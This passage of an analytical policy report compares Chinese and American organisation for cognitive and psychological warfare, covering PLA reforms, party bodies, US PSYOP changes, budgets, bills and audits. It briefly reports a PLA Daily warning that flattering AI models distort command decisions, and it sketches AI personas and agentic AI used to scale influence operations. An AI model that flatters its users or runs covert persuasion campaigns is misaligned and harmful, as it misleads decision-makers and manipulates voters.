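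In a study published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Naganuma (2025) treats the Strategic Support Force and its successors as the likely military operators of psychological campaigns. He points out that Chinese state television described the force as having this role in 2016, and that authors from Unit 61716 wrote about equipment for such campaigns in a defence technology journal in 2018, six years before the reorganisation.

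Base 311 is most likely in the Cyberspace Force, either under the new operations base or alongside it, which would put hackers and psychological warfare specialists under one commander. It could also have gone back to the political officers, who are still active in this field. In that case the two groups would again be separate, as they were before 2015.

### Cognitive domain operations

PLA writers increasingly use "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to affect what people think. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024), a RAND analyst, told a US congressional commission that this has been the Chinese military's primary concept for influence operations that use networks since the late 2010s. Such operations previously came under public opinion warfare, one of the "three warfares", which are classified by method. The newer concept is based on dividing war into physical, information and cognitive domains,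 or roughly objects, data and minds.

Naganuma reviewed articles on the subject in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. In an early article, from 2015, two writers described using actions in all three domains together to control the will, ideas and thinking of people, organisations and states. For example, bombing a power station and posting about the blackout could be parts of one operation. In a 2022 article, Liu Shuguang defined the work as a contest over consciousness and thought, in peace as well as war, in which one side selects, processes and transmits information to change the other's judgment. The targets include leaders, soldiers, elites and ordinary people. The ultimate aim is to make an opponent submit without fighting, or to ensure victory with little fighting.

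The concept has attracted officers on the technical side. Guo Yunfei, president of a university that now belongs to the Cyberspace Force, wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2020 that modern war takes place in these three domains. He linked the struggle over minds to the ancient Chinese idea of attacking the heart.

These articles are arguments by officers and academics and do not assign tasks to units. The PLA's formal doctrine is in other texts, headed by a trial outline on joint operations from November 2020, and the Pentagon says dozens of subordinate texts have yet to be issued. Naganuma found nothing on cognitive domain operations in China's 2019 defence white paper, and found that the officers had no agreed definition even of "domain". But the concept is gaining official standing. After Xi called in October 2022 for a larger share of combat forces from new domains, *PLA Daily* argued that the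 cognitive domain was one of them. A year later, the party committee at China's state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win "cognitive war".

### What PLA writers want from generative AI

"Intelligentised" warfare is the PLA's name for a stage of war in which artificial intelligence shapes how forces sense, decide and fight. It follows the mechanised stage, dominated by tanks and aircraft, and the "informatised" stage, dominated by networks and sensors. PLA theorists describe AI-driven cognitive warfare as using AI, analysis of large data sets and psychological operations together to manipulate an enemy's perceptions and slow its decisions, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025).

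PLA writers' proposals for AI concentrate on forgery and targeting. The *PLA Daily* articles that Naganuma summarises describe fake voices, videos, images, documents and handwriting. Some writers also look ahead to drugs and brain-computer interfaces that would affect the brain directly, though another contributor doubts that brain science will be ready soon. Naganuma cites no officer who proposes software that befriends a voter and talks to them for weeks, as the 200 personas would.

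Procurement papers are better evidence of intent than articles, because a unit that publishes a request is prepared to spend money on it. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, found PLA requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. The PLA has probably gone beyond requests in intelligence work. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA is likely using language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied a model based on DeepSeek's.

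AI would also make it harder to recognise messages from mainland China. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Taiwanese readers could spot some Chinese messages because people in Taiwan and on the mainland use different expressions. Naganuma expects PLA campaigns to be considerably harder to counter if generative AI removes such clues. Current models write fluently in the idiom of almost any large audience, so they can probably do this already.

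Some PLA writers are more cautious about trusting AI in their own headquarters. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned that models that flatter their users pose a "severe threat" to command decisions, as Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post. The same flaw could undermine step five of a persuasion campaign, measuring results, if a commander asked the software how well its own messages were working.

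According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the PLA is experimenting with AI for cognitive domain operations, but it is unclear whether AI has a settled place in Chinese doctrine and operational planning.

### The party, the ministries and their contractors

Most of the Chinese bodies that try to influence foreign opinion are outside the PLA. The party's Central Propaganda Department, now called the Publicity Department in English, controls the domestic press and film and writes most of the messages for use abroad. The United Front Work Department cultivates people outside the party, including Taiwanese and overseas Chinese. The Ministry of Public Security runs the national police, and the Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet, and its director is also a deputy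 head of the Propaganda Department.

Naganuma describes a rough division of labour in which the Propaganda Department supplies the story and the two ministries spread it through contractors. He cites Spamouflage, a large network of false accounts that researchers attribute mainly to the police. He also describes a 2023 case in which a city police bureau in Jiangsu province worked with a local branch of the Cyberspace Administration and a company that had earlier held contracts with the Ministry of State Security.

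Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, gives the fullest public account of who hires whom. In January 2026 it published an analysis of the methods China used in 2025. The table combines summaries of that analysis from the Taipei Times (2026) and OCAC News, a Taiwanese government outlet.

| Body | Main responsibility | What it hires companies for, according to Taiwan |
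|---|---|---|
| Central Propaganda Department | The party's message | False news sites; commentators and automated accounts |
| United Front Work Department | Allies outside the party | Commentators and automated accounts |
| Cyberspace Administration | Internet regulation | Data on politicians and opinion leaders; commentators and automated accounts |
| Ministry of Public Security | Police | False news sites; commentators and automated accounts |
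| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence | Data on politicians and opinion leaders |
| Political Work Department | The PLA's political officers | Data on politicians and opinion leaders |
| Cyberspace Force | Cyber and psychological warfare | Commentators and automated accounts |

Five bodies appear to pay for much the same work. The Taipei Times and OCAC News name different clients for the commentators and automated accounts, so some of the overlap may come from how each outlet condensed the analysis. But there is also overlap within the Taipei Times report, which says three organisations hire companies to collect data on Taiwanese public figures. It also describes three more tasks in which the companies themselves write the software, generate the videos and choose the audience.

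The bureau counted 45,590 false accounts in 2025, up about 62 percent from 28,216 the year before, while the number of false messages rose only about 7 percent, from 2.159 million to 2.314 million. That would fit a move from a few accounts that post a lot to many that post less, as in a campaign of AI personas, but it would also fit better detection. In April 2026 the bureau reported another 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages, and said the operators had used generative AI to produce the messages (Taipei Times, 2026). The bureau is the target's own intelligence service and has reasons to stress the threat. Its figures measure output, not how many people changed their minds.

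### How tight is the direction from the top?

There is a strong case that Beijing coordinates these bodies closely. One member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, leads the committee for united front work, and another leads the propaganda committee. In July 2023 a national conference on internet policy brought together the heads of the United Front Work Department, the Cyberspace Administration, the police and the intelligence ministry with a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. A similar American meeting would include the deputy defense secretary, the FBI and the CIA, but the United States has no government propaganda department.

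Some cyber and influence campaigns also look coordinated. During drills around Taiwan between 29 December 2025 and 2 January 2026, 799 abnormal accounts spread more than 19,000 messages while hackers made millions of intrusion attempts, according to Focus Taiwan's *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (2026). In the April 2025 drills, Chinese hackers combined the two by taking over more than a dozen accounts on a popular Taiwanese bulletin board and using them to claim that China had blockaded the island's gas shipments.

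The police can also take part. The Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Bounty* reports that when the Guangzhou police offered a reward for information on 20 members of Taiwan's military cyber command, the members' photographs and identity numbers appeared across the Chinese internet within minutes, along with a detailed report accusing them of a cyberattack. The case involved all three warfares, and the visible actors were the police and state media rather than the PLA.

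Shared timing does not prove a common plan, however, because the PLA announces many of its drills and several agencies could each exploit the same one independently. Shared themes do not prove one either, because every official knows the party's line on Taiwan. The bounty is better evidence, since a detailed report that appears within minutes must have been prepared beforehand.

Wuthnow's account of the high command suggests the opposite. Xi spends most of his time on politics, diplomacy and the economy, and the Central Military Commission has few members with technical expertise. It now has three forces to supervise instead of one, and Wuthnow warns that they could become fiefdoms whose leaders keep embarrassing news from the top. The commission has also lost senior people. The authorities suspended Miao Hua, the head of its Political Work Department, in November 2024 and reportedly detained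 He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, in March 2025.

The commander of the PLA's Eastern Theatre, who would run a war over Taiwan, does not control the Cyberspace Force. The centre has to assign cyber units to the theatre, and Wuthnow expects trouble over how to allocate them. The theatre also does some persuasion of its own. During the 2022 drills it posted a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate from close by, and Taiwanese fact-checkers found signs that it was a composite.

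Costello describes a centralised apparatus and Wuthnow a stretched high command. The two accounts are compatible because Costello mainly covers technical collection and hacking inside one force. No comparable reform has joined the Cyberspace Force to the police, the Propaganda Department or the United Front Work Department. The evidence best supports central control over themes and major occasions, while separate organisations and their contractors do the daily work in parallel. Coordination is probably closest around Taiwan, where the themes are oldest and operations can be timed to the drills. Most of the public evidence also comes from Taiwan, so it may overstate how well China coordinates elsewhere.

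### Running 200 personas from China

If the Cyberspace Force has kept the psychological warfare units, it could run the 200 personas against voters in a NATO country without outside help. Its hackers could steal the documents, its psychological warfare staff could set the personas' instructions, and one commander could oversee everything. In this respect it would resemble Russia's GRU more than any American or British command.

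The PLA would face competition at home. The Ministry of State Security could also steal the documents and hire a company to do the rest of the operation. The police or the Propaganda Department could pay a company to register accounts and generate conversations without stealing anything. A company with several official clients might sell the same software to two of them. Only Xi has authority over all of the PLA, the party departments and the ministries.

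Defence against foreign persuasion would be simpler to assign in China than in any NATO country, because the bodies that persuade foreigners also police what Chinese citizens read. Since 2020, the Cyberspace Administration's rules have required platforms to promote the party's ideas and ban content that the regulator considers harmful to national security or unity. Officials would not have to prove that a persona was foreign before removing it, and the same power lets them silence Chinese critics. The police also treat people who run influence operations against China as criminals. In October 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xiamen police solicits clues on illegal activities* (2025), the Xiamen force offered a reward for clues about 18 members of what it called Taiwan's "psychological warfare unit". It accused them of running smear websites and producing fake videos.

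## American orders, budgets and bills of 2025 and 2026

China kept its hackers and psychological warfare units together when it reorganised in 2024. The United States has since reorganised its persuasion and cyber forces separately. The Army closed its information operations command and began to merge two groups of persuasion specialists. Cyber Command asked for much more money for AI, and members of Congress proposed new offices, names and approval rules.

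Some of these changes are already binding, and others may never happen. An order binds the forces once a defense secretary or service chief issues it, but Congress must approve the money in a budget request. A provision in a bill has no effect until both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it.

| Step | Date | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the 1st Information Operations Command | 8 May 2025 | Done |
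| Return to the name PSYOP | 2 December 2025 | In force |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | 18 December 2025 | Law |
| Merger of the Army's PSYOP and information operations specialists | First class graduated on 2 April 2026 | Under way |
| $138 million for Cyber Command's AI work | Fiscal 2027 budget | Requested |
| Defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 | House vote on 22 July 2026 | Proposed |

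### The Army closes a command

On 8 May 2025 the Army closed its only active-duty information operations command, the 1st Information Operations Command at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The command dated from 2002 and sent teams to help regional commanders combine their information tools, according to the U.S. Army's *Inactivation of Army's only active-duty information operations command* (2025). It belonged to Army Cyber Command and also had cyber "red teams", which attack friendly networks to find their weaknesses. Its closure removed one of the few units where American information planners and network specialists worked together.

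The Army presented the closure as part of a plan to fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together by 2030. Colonel Willie Rodney, the last commander, said the Army had created the command because it "didn't know how to integrate non-kinetics into the fight", meaning tools other than physical force. He thinks the need remains, but the Army now wants all its forces to do this work rather than leave it to one command.

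New theatre information advantage detachments, each responsible for one region, take over part of the work. The Army has aligned them with its multi-domain task forces, which combine long-range missiles with cyber and electronic warfare units. This arrangement suits a campaign in one country, where a regional commander is already in charge, but it does not help with personas that operate in several regions at once.

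### PSYOP gets its old name back

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon on 2 December 2025 to stop using the term "military information support operations" and return to "psychological operations". In the Department of War's (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025) *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), he wrote that the older term matched the work better, removed confusion and served his aim to "revive the warrior ethos". Robert Gates had dropped the older term in 2010 because of how it sounded, which was also part of Hegseth's reason for restoring it.

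The order did not change any legal powers. Hegseth specified that PSYOP has the same meaning as the term in existing statutes, and he kept the definition limited to foreign audiences. He put the office of the assistant secretary for special operations in charge of the change, so responsibility for persuasion stayed on the special operations side of the Pentagon.

Hegseth also told the under secretary for policy to revise the Pentagon's restricted 2016 PSYOP instruction, with a target of finishing by the end of September 2026. He asked only that the revision be consistent with his order, which concerns terminology, though it could also have settled who must approve a chatbot's replies.

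### One branch for planners and persuaders

The Army is combining its psychological operations (PSYOP) and information operations career fields. PSYOP soldiers study foreign audiences and produce messages for them. Information operations officers work on the staffs of large formations and help commanders use messages, deception and other tools together. Army order 083-26 puts both groups under the John F. Kennedy Special Warfare Center and School, which trains the Army's special operations soldiers. The Army first called the combined branch "Information Warfare" and then went back to "Psychological Operations".

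The Army Special Warfare Center and School's *Information Warfare (IWar)*, written while the first name was still in use, lists three activities for the new branch: PSYOP, deception and operational security. These are three of the five pillars in the 2006 joint manual. The other two are electronic warfare and computer network operations, and the Army's cyber soldiers still have the separate branch they received in 2014. The merger therefore removes a division among persuasion specialists but brings them no closer to the cyber branch.

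Training has started before the branch formally exists. Forty-four students, including reservists, members of the National Guard and people from other services, completed the first redesigned course on 2 April 2026. The school expected the branch to begin work no earlier than about nine months after the Army secretary signed its founding order, which was still under review. It expected Army headquarters to consider the order in the first three months of 2026, so the branch would start late that year at the earliest.

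Wasickanin supports the merger, arguing that adversaries are outmanoeuvring the United States in the information environment while the Army's specialists are scattered across commands, branches and schools. He writes that a single branch can train officers who understand audiences and can also fit messages into a commander's battle plan. The old course concentrated on messages to large populations and on discouraging recruitment by insurgents. In one exercise on the new course, students look for ways to disrupt an enemy commander's decisions during a simulated major war. The new course also uses AI to help students produce solutions faster.

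Wasickanin's main example does not fit the new course well. He cites disinformation on social media during tensions in the Black Sea in 2025, which confused NATO partners and turned public opinion against American policy. That campaign targeted the public, but the course has shifted towards influencing enemy commanders. An AI system that talks to thousands of voters resembles the campaign much more than it resembles the course's exercise. Wasickanin is a public affairs officer writing in the school's own journal, and his evidence is a curriculum and a graduation, without any results from the field.

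David Cowan, the former PSYOP training commander, replied in Small Wars Journal that the merger is at best "administrative housekeeping". He accepts the diagnosis and agrees that the new course improves initial training, but objects that the merger does not give any brigade another soldier or any division another planner. The Army organises its staffs around six "warfighting functions", among them intelligence, protection and fires, each with its own cell and a chief who takes part in planning. Information is not a warfighting function, and Cowan argues that a new qualification course cannot give it that standing.

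He also objects to where the Army has put the merged branch. Information operations officers did this work for ordinary corps and divisions. If they move into a special operations school, he expects special operations priorities to come first. About three-quarters of the Army's PSYOP soldiers are reservists, who need time to mobilise and may arrive after the important decisions.

The Army has few active-duty PSYOP soldiers and could end up with fewer. Cowan counts two active groups, the 4th and the 8th, which mainly support special operations. The Army planned to deactivate the 8th, along with its 3rd and 9th battalions, in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. Cowan still described this as a plan on 3 August, and it is unclear whether the Army has carried it out. If it has, one active group now serves both special operations and the rest of the Army.

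The school answers the objection about location by describing the new branch as part of the conventional Army. Soldiers who want special operations posts would volunteer and pass a separate selection, as infantry soldiers do for the Ranger Regiment. This weakens Cowan's claim that the Army is folding its planners into a special operations branch. But the special operations school will still write the courses and lead modernisation, and calling the branch conventional does not by itself mean that its soldiers will be assigned to division headquarters.

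Cowan's claim that the merger adds no capability is harder to answer, because Wasickanin names no new unit or post. The school describes the change as "fiscally sound modernization" and says earlier cuts to both career fields were among the considerations, but denies a direct connection.

His own remedy is to make information a seventh warfighting function, as the Marine Corps has done, with a lieutenant general in charge. He concedes that the Army has rejected similar proposals before and that it carried out a successful deception in the 1991 Gulf War without such a change.

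AI may partly make up for the loss of soldiers, because a small team with good software can write and translate as much as a much larger unit once did. It is less able to replace officers who know a foreign audience well or who can take responsibility for what an army tells that audience.

### What Cyber Command is for, and what its AI money buys

Cyber Command still has the three missions in the Joint Chiefs' 2018 manual, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). The command defends the country, defends the military's own networks, and supports other commanders through four headquarters, each led by one of the services. Rudd, who heads both the command and the National Security Agency, prepared the statement for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

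None of these missions is persuasion. Rudd comes closest when he says that the Marine Corps headquarters supports allies and partners who disrupt terrorist messages online. He also says that Russian cyber actors try to divide Ukraine's Western supporters and that his command supports the American headquarters for Europe, but he does not give his command the task of answering Russian messages.

In 2025 the command's teams went on more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions, searching partner countries' networks for intruders at those countries' invitation. The 200 personas would not show up as intruders on those networks either. The command also exchanges information with more than a hundred companies under a voluntary programme called UNDERADVISEMENT. The programme might be useful for sharing warnings about false accounts, but Rudd describes it as a way to close vulnerabilities and remove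 threats from networks.

Congress has given the head of Cyber Command control over nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget. The budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise the command's AI funding from $5 million to $138 million, which is still only about 3.5 percent of the $4 billion.

The planned uses are technical. AI would help to choose targets, plan missions, analyse malware, detect intrusions sooner and write threat reports. Some of the money would pay for shared tools, including cloud computing, generative models and AI agents. Rudd similarly lists collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control. The Pentagon sometimes describes cyber operations as a way to "influence" an enemy without force, by which it means affecting the enemy's systems, such as its air defences.

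None of the published purposes of the $138 million concerns influencing people. That is good evidence of what the command has asked for, but weaker evidence of what it could do, because generative models and agents are general tools. A team that can use them to summarise stolen documents could also use them to write posts in a foreign electorate's language. The team would need an order and PSYOP approval to publish them, but not a new budget line. Secret programmes could also have purposes that a public budget does not show.

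The money had not arrived by mid-November. The draft defence spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated 15 November, more than six weeks into the new fiscal year, and the committee had not yet considered it.

### Special operations asks for AI agents

The clearest American request for AI-enabled persuasion came from Special Operations Command. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025), an article in The Intercept, describes a list of technologies that the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI for psychological operations (PSYOP), along with cameras, sensors and directed-energy weapons. Officials wanted a contractor to supply "agentic" AI, which works with little human instruction, or several language models with specialised roles, to "increase the scale of influence operations".

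Language models with specialised roles could carry out most of the persona campaign described at the start. One could write posts, another answer replies, and a third track which arguments worked. Officials said that online discussion moves too fast for soldiers to engage with it adequately, and that software would let them "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told Biddle it was pursuing AI-enabled capabilities under Pentagon rules that require human oversight and decision-making. He also said its online PSYOP does not target the American public. However, the software would lose most of the speed the command wants if an officer had to read every reply before it went out.

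It is unclear whether Special Operations Command has bought such a system. Its wish list is evidence only of intent, and the planning period runs to between 2030 and 2032. The command asked for AI to work on audiences, whereas Cyber Command asked for AI mainly to work on networks.

In June 2026 Representative Abraham Hamadeh proposed that the same command report to Congress by 15 January 2027 on AI for "human domain mapping". Such software would combine surveys, ethnographic research and public information with maps to track what local people think, detect narratives and forecast behaviour. His text describes existing tools as "fragmented, slow, and too coarse". A PSYOP unit needs this information to decide whom to address and to judge whether its messages worked, even if a chatbot can write fluent messages without it.

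### What Congress enacted for 2026

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, after the House passed it by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. An authorisation act sets policy for the Pentagon and approves spending levels, but a separate spending bill provides the money.

The act forbids the Pentagon to spend money on changing the authorities of Cyber Command's commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On a plain reading, this would hinder attempts to give the command a persuasion mission as well as attempts to weaken it. Congress also ordered exercises to compare different ways of commanding cyberspace operations. One option could have been a joint command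 for hacking and persuasion, although the research service does not mention it.

The act's AI provisions mostly concern the safety and origin of the software. The Pentagon must write a security policy for its AI systems that covers poisoned training data and "jailbreaks" (prompts that make a model break its rules). It must create a team to assess models and a committee to plan for more advanced AI. Without a waiver, it may not use systems from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models the PLA is probably using. A PSYOP unit's chatbot would have to meet these requirements, but none of them limits the messages it may send to a foreign audience.

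One provision concerns disinformation. It tightens a rule on military recruiting contracts that is meant to keep the Pentagon from rating news outlets for accuracy or buying such ratings. The research service's selection includes no provision on PSYOP or the definition of cognitive warfare, but it covers only part of a very long act.

### The 2027 defence bill

The House has passed one version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved another. The House vote on 22 July 2026 was 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reports 219 to 206, but the research service is the better source because it cites the roll call. The House also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility, which is likely to make a compromise harder.

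The Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June. But on 14 July, a motion to begin debate in the full Senate received only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget.

The Senate had still not passed a bill by 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text. To become law by early December, the bill would have had to pass the Senate, be negotiated between the chambers and pass both again within seven weeks. Its provisions are therefore best treated as proposals. The delay is not unusual, since Trump signed the previous act only in mid-December.

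#### An under secretary for "information"

The Senate Armed Services Committee would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information, and networks. According to the committee's summary, the official would hold the existing jobs of chief information officer, who is responsible for the department's computer systems, and principal cyber adviser, who oversees Cyber Command. The entry does not mention PSYOP, influence or the information operations adviser whose post Congress created in 2019, so "information" in the title almost certainly means information technology rather than persuasion.

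The new post could even widen the split between responsibility for hacking and responsibility for persuasion. The under secretary for policy, who approves most PSYOP programmes, would have a counterpart of equal rank for cyber, and only the defense secretary or the deputy secretary could settle a dispute between them.

In its summary, the committee also calls for a report on how emerging technologies could support work on cognitive warfare. It wants an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources for its growing responsibilities. A pilot programme would let contractors gain and keep access to networks under the command's authority. Contractors could help with the theft in step two of the persona campaign, but the programme does not cover the conversations.

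#### Information as a domain

House members offered other proposals as amendments, which the House Armed Services Committee published as offered in a package dated 3 June 2026. Some may have been changed or dropped before the House vote in July.

Representative Joe Wilson proposed that the defense secretary decide within 180 days whether information should be a domain of warfare, alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. If the secretary decided it should, the Pentagon would have to revise its doctrine and plan for information as an essential part of a mission instead of a supporting one. It would also have to strengthen careers in PSYOP, electronic warfare, public affairs and parts of cyber work, and reduce redundancy among them.

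Designating information as a domain could raise its standing, much as Cowan wants for the Army. But Wilson did not propose putting anyone in charge of the domain. Cyber Command and Special Operations Command could both present AI-enabled persuasion as part of it, and the secretary would still have to choose between them.

#### Another name in the statute

Representative Trent Kelly proposed replacing "military information support operations" with "psychological and cognitive warfare" in the law that lists Special Operations Command's activities. Hegseth's order equates PSYOP with the older term as it appears in statutes that predate the order, so that equivalence would not cover the new phrase.

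"Cognitive warfare" has no settled meaning, and NATO's version includes protecting a country's own population as well as influencing opponents. Special Operations Command could cite the new wording to claim a wider role in AI-enabled persuasion, possibly including defence against it. But the same law covers each activity only as far as it relates to special operations, and Kelly did not propose changing that limit.

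#### A new centre for the Army

Wilson also proposed an Army Information Operations Center of Excellence. He argued that the Army's PSYOP, electronic warfare, public affairs and cyber operations remain fragmented, especially since the 1st Information Operations Command closed. The centre would write doctrine, train planners, assess results and bring the four specialities together.

This would restore some of what the Army closed in 2025 by putting cyber and persuasion back under one organisation. It might also duplicate the work of the special operations school, which the Army has just made the lead for PSYOP and information operations. Wilson's text does not specify how the two would divide doctrine and training. The text would require an annual public report on the centre's work, which would give outsiders better evidence of results than a graduation does.

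#### Approval by colonels

Wilson's third proposal was a study of whether colonels and Navy captains, who routinely order tactical actions in other kinds of warfare, could also approve information operations. The Pentagon's 2013 directive gives four-star combatant commanders the main responsibility for these operations. Wilson argues that this causes delays because those commanders have many other duties, and that messages go out of date quickly.

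The study would have to weigh speed against the risk that a colonel's message breaks the law, contradicts American policy or provokes a foreign government. It would also consider alternatives, including more staff for the senior commanders, standing orders, and advance approval for certain kinds of activity.

Advance approval by category best suits conversational AI. A commander could approve a type of audience, a set of topics and rules for ending a conversation, and the software would work within them. Moving the decision from a general to a colonel would let a campaign start sooner, but neither could read thousands of replies a day.

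## What American auditors found about gaps and duplication

Two offices audit the commands and staffs that these orders and bills would reorganize: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), which works inside the Pentagon. Between 2019 and 2025 they completed five reviews that bear on the division between hacking and persuasion.

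### A strategy that nobody had to carry out

In 2019 GAO examined whether the Pentagon had carried out its 2016 strategy for operations in the information environment, and whether senior officials were overseeing the work. The full report is classified, but the public account is in *Information Environment* (Kirschbaum, 2021), the testimony that the GAO director in charge of the audit gave to a House subcommittee. His team interviewed officials and compared the department's strategy and guidance with its actions.

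The Pentagon had written no plan for carrying out the strategy and no investment framework for deciding which gaps to fill first. Officials said many of the strategy's tasks were worded in a way that made them impossible to carry out. Kirschbaum accepted that this might be true of some, but mainly blamed the steering group. It had set up no process for overseeing the work and had moved on to writing a new concept and then a new strategy. The principal cyber adviser's office had managed its own strategies of 2015 and 2018 with deadlines, named senior leaders and regular progress reports.

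The under secretary for policy was responsible for most oversight of information operations but had delegated the bulk of it to a deputy assistant secretary, whose main job was special operations and counter-terrorism. The acquisition office supervised electronic warfare, the intelligence office supervised deception and operations security, and two assistant secretaries supervised cyber operations and PSYOP. The officials in charge of these tools each outranked the deputy assistant secretary, reported to a different under secretary, or both. If the deputy assistant secretary wanted hackers and PSYOP units to support each other, he or she had to persuade these officials, who could ignore the request.

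The special operations office knows more about persuasion than any other part of the Pentagon, which is an argument for this arrangement, but Kirschbaum's criticism was about time and rank. The under secretary had never assessed how much work the oversight job involved, although the deputy defense secretary had ordered an assessment in 2018. No policy gave the steering group formal power to settle disputes.

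GAO also found that the Pentagon had not clearly defined the roles of the regional commands and Cyber Command. It made five recommendations:

- set up a process for carrying out the next strategy, and hold offices accountable for it
- assess the workload and resources that oversight requires
- give the steering group formal responsibilities
- review the department's information forces and the problems they face in working together
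- define the roles of the regional commands and Cyber Command

The Pentagon rejected all five. It classed its reasons as sensitive, so outsiders cannot judge them. In Section 1631, Congress then required the review of information forces, and a year later it limited some funding until the Pentagon had completed the review and issued a new strategy. In 2022 the defense secretary set up an Office of Information Operations Policy, a specialist team and a general officer's post to help the principal information operations adviser. These changes provided full-time staff for information operations but did not put the separate tools under one official.

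### What 25 defence organisations said they lacked

For GAO's *Information Environment* (2022), auditors sent a questionnaire about threats, obstacles and new technology to 25 defence organisations, including all 11 combatant commands and five of the armed services. They received the answers between September and December 2021. The sample does not represent the whole Defense Department. The report contains questions for Congress instead of recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with it.

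Twenty-three organisations said training was an obstacle to their information work, 21 named personnel, 20 each named funding, information technology and policy, and 18 named the way they were organised. When GAO asked for the five most important obstacles, personnel, funding and information technology each got 13 votes, organisation got 10 and training got 9. Organisations may prefer to report obstacles that a bigger budget would remove, so the answers probably understate structural problems. The Navy, however, acknowledged that it had no central, coherent management of its efforts to inform and persuade.

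Twenty-four organisations told GAO that they regarded malicious cyber activity against their own systems as a threat, and 23 of them put it among their top five. Nineteen regarded attempts to influence the morale or decisions of their staff as a threat, but only four put these in their top five. The 200 personas would fall into this second category only if they talked to Pentagon staff. GAO had asked about threats to each organisation, so a campaign aimed at voters might not have counted at all.

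### A persuasion force at 60 percent of its strength

The Army's PSYOP units, which do most of the Pentagon's persuasion work, were severely short of people. For DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD Military Information Support Operations Workforce* (2024), inspectors spent most of 2023 studying how well the Army recruited, trained and kept PSYOP soldiers. They examined staffing and deployment records and interviewed soldiers from all four PSYOP groups, two active-duty and two reserve. The reserve groups support forces outside special operations.

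In fiscal 2023 the four groups together had 60 percent of their authorised strength. Under Army rules, a unit with less than 69 percent of its required strength ready to deploy gets the lowest personnel rating. The reserve groups had a quarter of the captains they needed. According to one group's commander, 16 of the 48 reserve detachments had no soldiers and another ten had commanders not qualified in PSYOP, leaving 22 with both soldiers and a qualified commander.

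Part of the cause was a rule that new officers could not join PSYOP directly. A graduate in advertising or anthropology had to start in another branch and apply to transfer after reaching captain. Reserve officers then had to fit the training around jobs and families, and some needed more than two years to finish it.

Online persuasion work drew in commanders, who are among the scarcest staff and the hardest to replace with software. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, asked the reserve for 25 PSYOP staff to work on its web operations team in Tampa, Florida. Leaders of one reserve group said that filling the request took two battalion commanders and five company commanders away from their units.

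DoD OIG also found that Army Special Operations Command had not studied the whole PSYOP workforce since 2003. A Pentagon instruction required the under secretary for personnel to report on information operations careers every year, but the office produced no reports, and its staff told the inspectors they did not know about the requirement.

Army Special Operations Command disputed some of these findings. It said that its last comprehensive study was in 2010 and that narrower work followed in 2016 and 2021. But the 2010 study predates the Army's separate PSYOP command, which was created in 2011 and closed in 2014. The command also denied that it was overusing its soldiers, and said that they spent two months at home for every month deployed. Leaders of one active group told inspectors that the true ratio was nearer one to one once they counted training and exercises, which Pentagon rules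 leave out. Both accounts can be accurate, but the group leaders' ratio is a better indicator of exhaustion.

The inspectors recommended that the personnel office start the annual reviews and that Army Special Operations Command assess the whole force before changing its structure. The assessment was to consider an active-duty PSYOP force for ordinary units, direct entry for new officers, and units that better match demand.

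The personnel office asked DoD OIG to reassign its task to the under secretary for policy, whose staff were already working on the subject. DoD OIG refused because the existing instruction still assigned the task to the personnel office. The command agreed that an assessment would be useful but would not delay its changes for one. Its commander had already approved the transfer of five active PSYOP battalions to Special Forces groups in September 2023.

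### Hundreds of cyber organisations

Congress also wanted to know how many organisations conduct cyber operations, and the Pentagon had no list. For GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), auditors requested data from 134 organisations, found 360 more in the process, and asked officials to check the totals. They counted 434 organisations that conduct cyber operations, with 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors. Another 70 organisations, with 3,390 staff, provide budget, personnel, policy or training support.

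The cyber force looks far larger than the four understaffed PSYOP groups, which Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, called "relatively small but very important" in a DoD OIG announcement. But GAO counted cyber units by battalion and squadron, and each PSYOP group contains several battalions. Most of the cyber staff also do work that is nothing like hacking. About 20,000, a third of the total, serve in Air Force communications squadrons that keep networks running, and the teams that carry out Cyber Command's main missions have about 5,100 military and civilian members. The cyber force is still much larger, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

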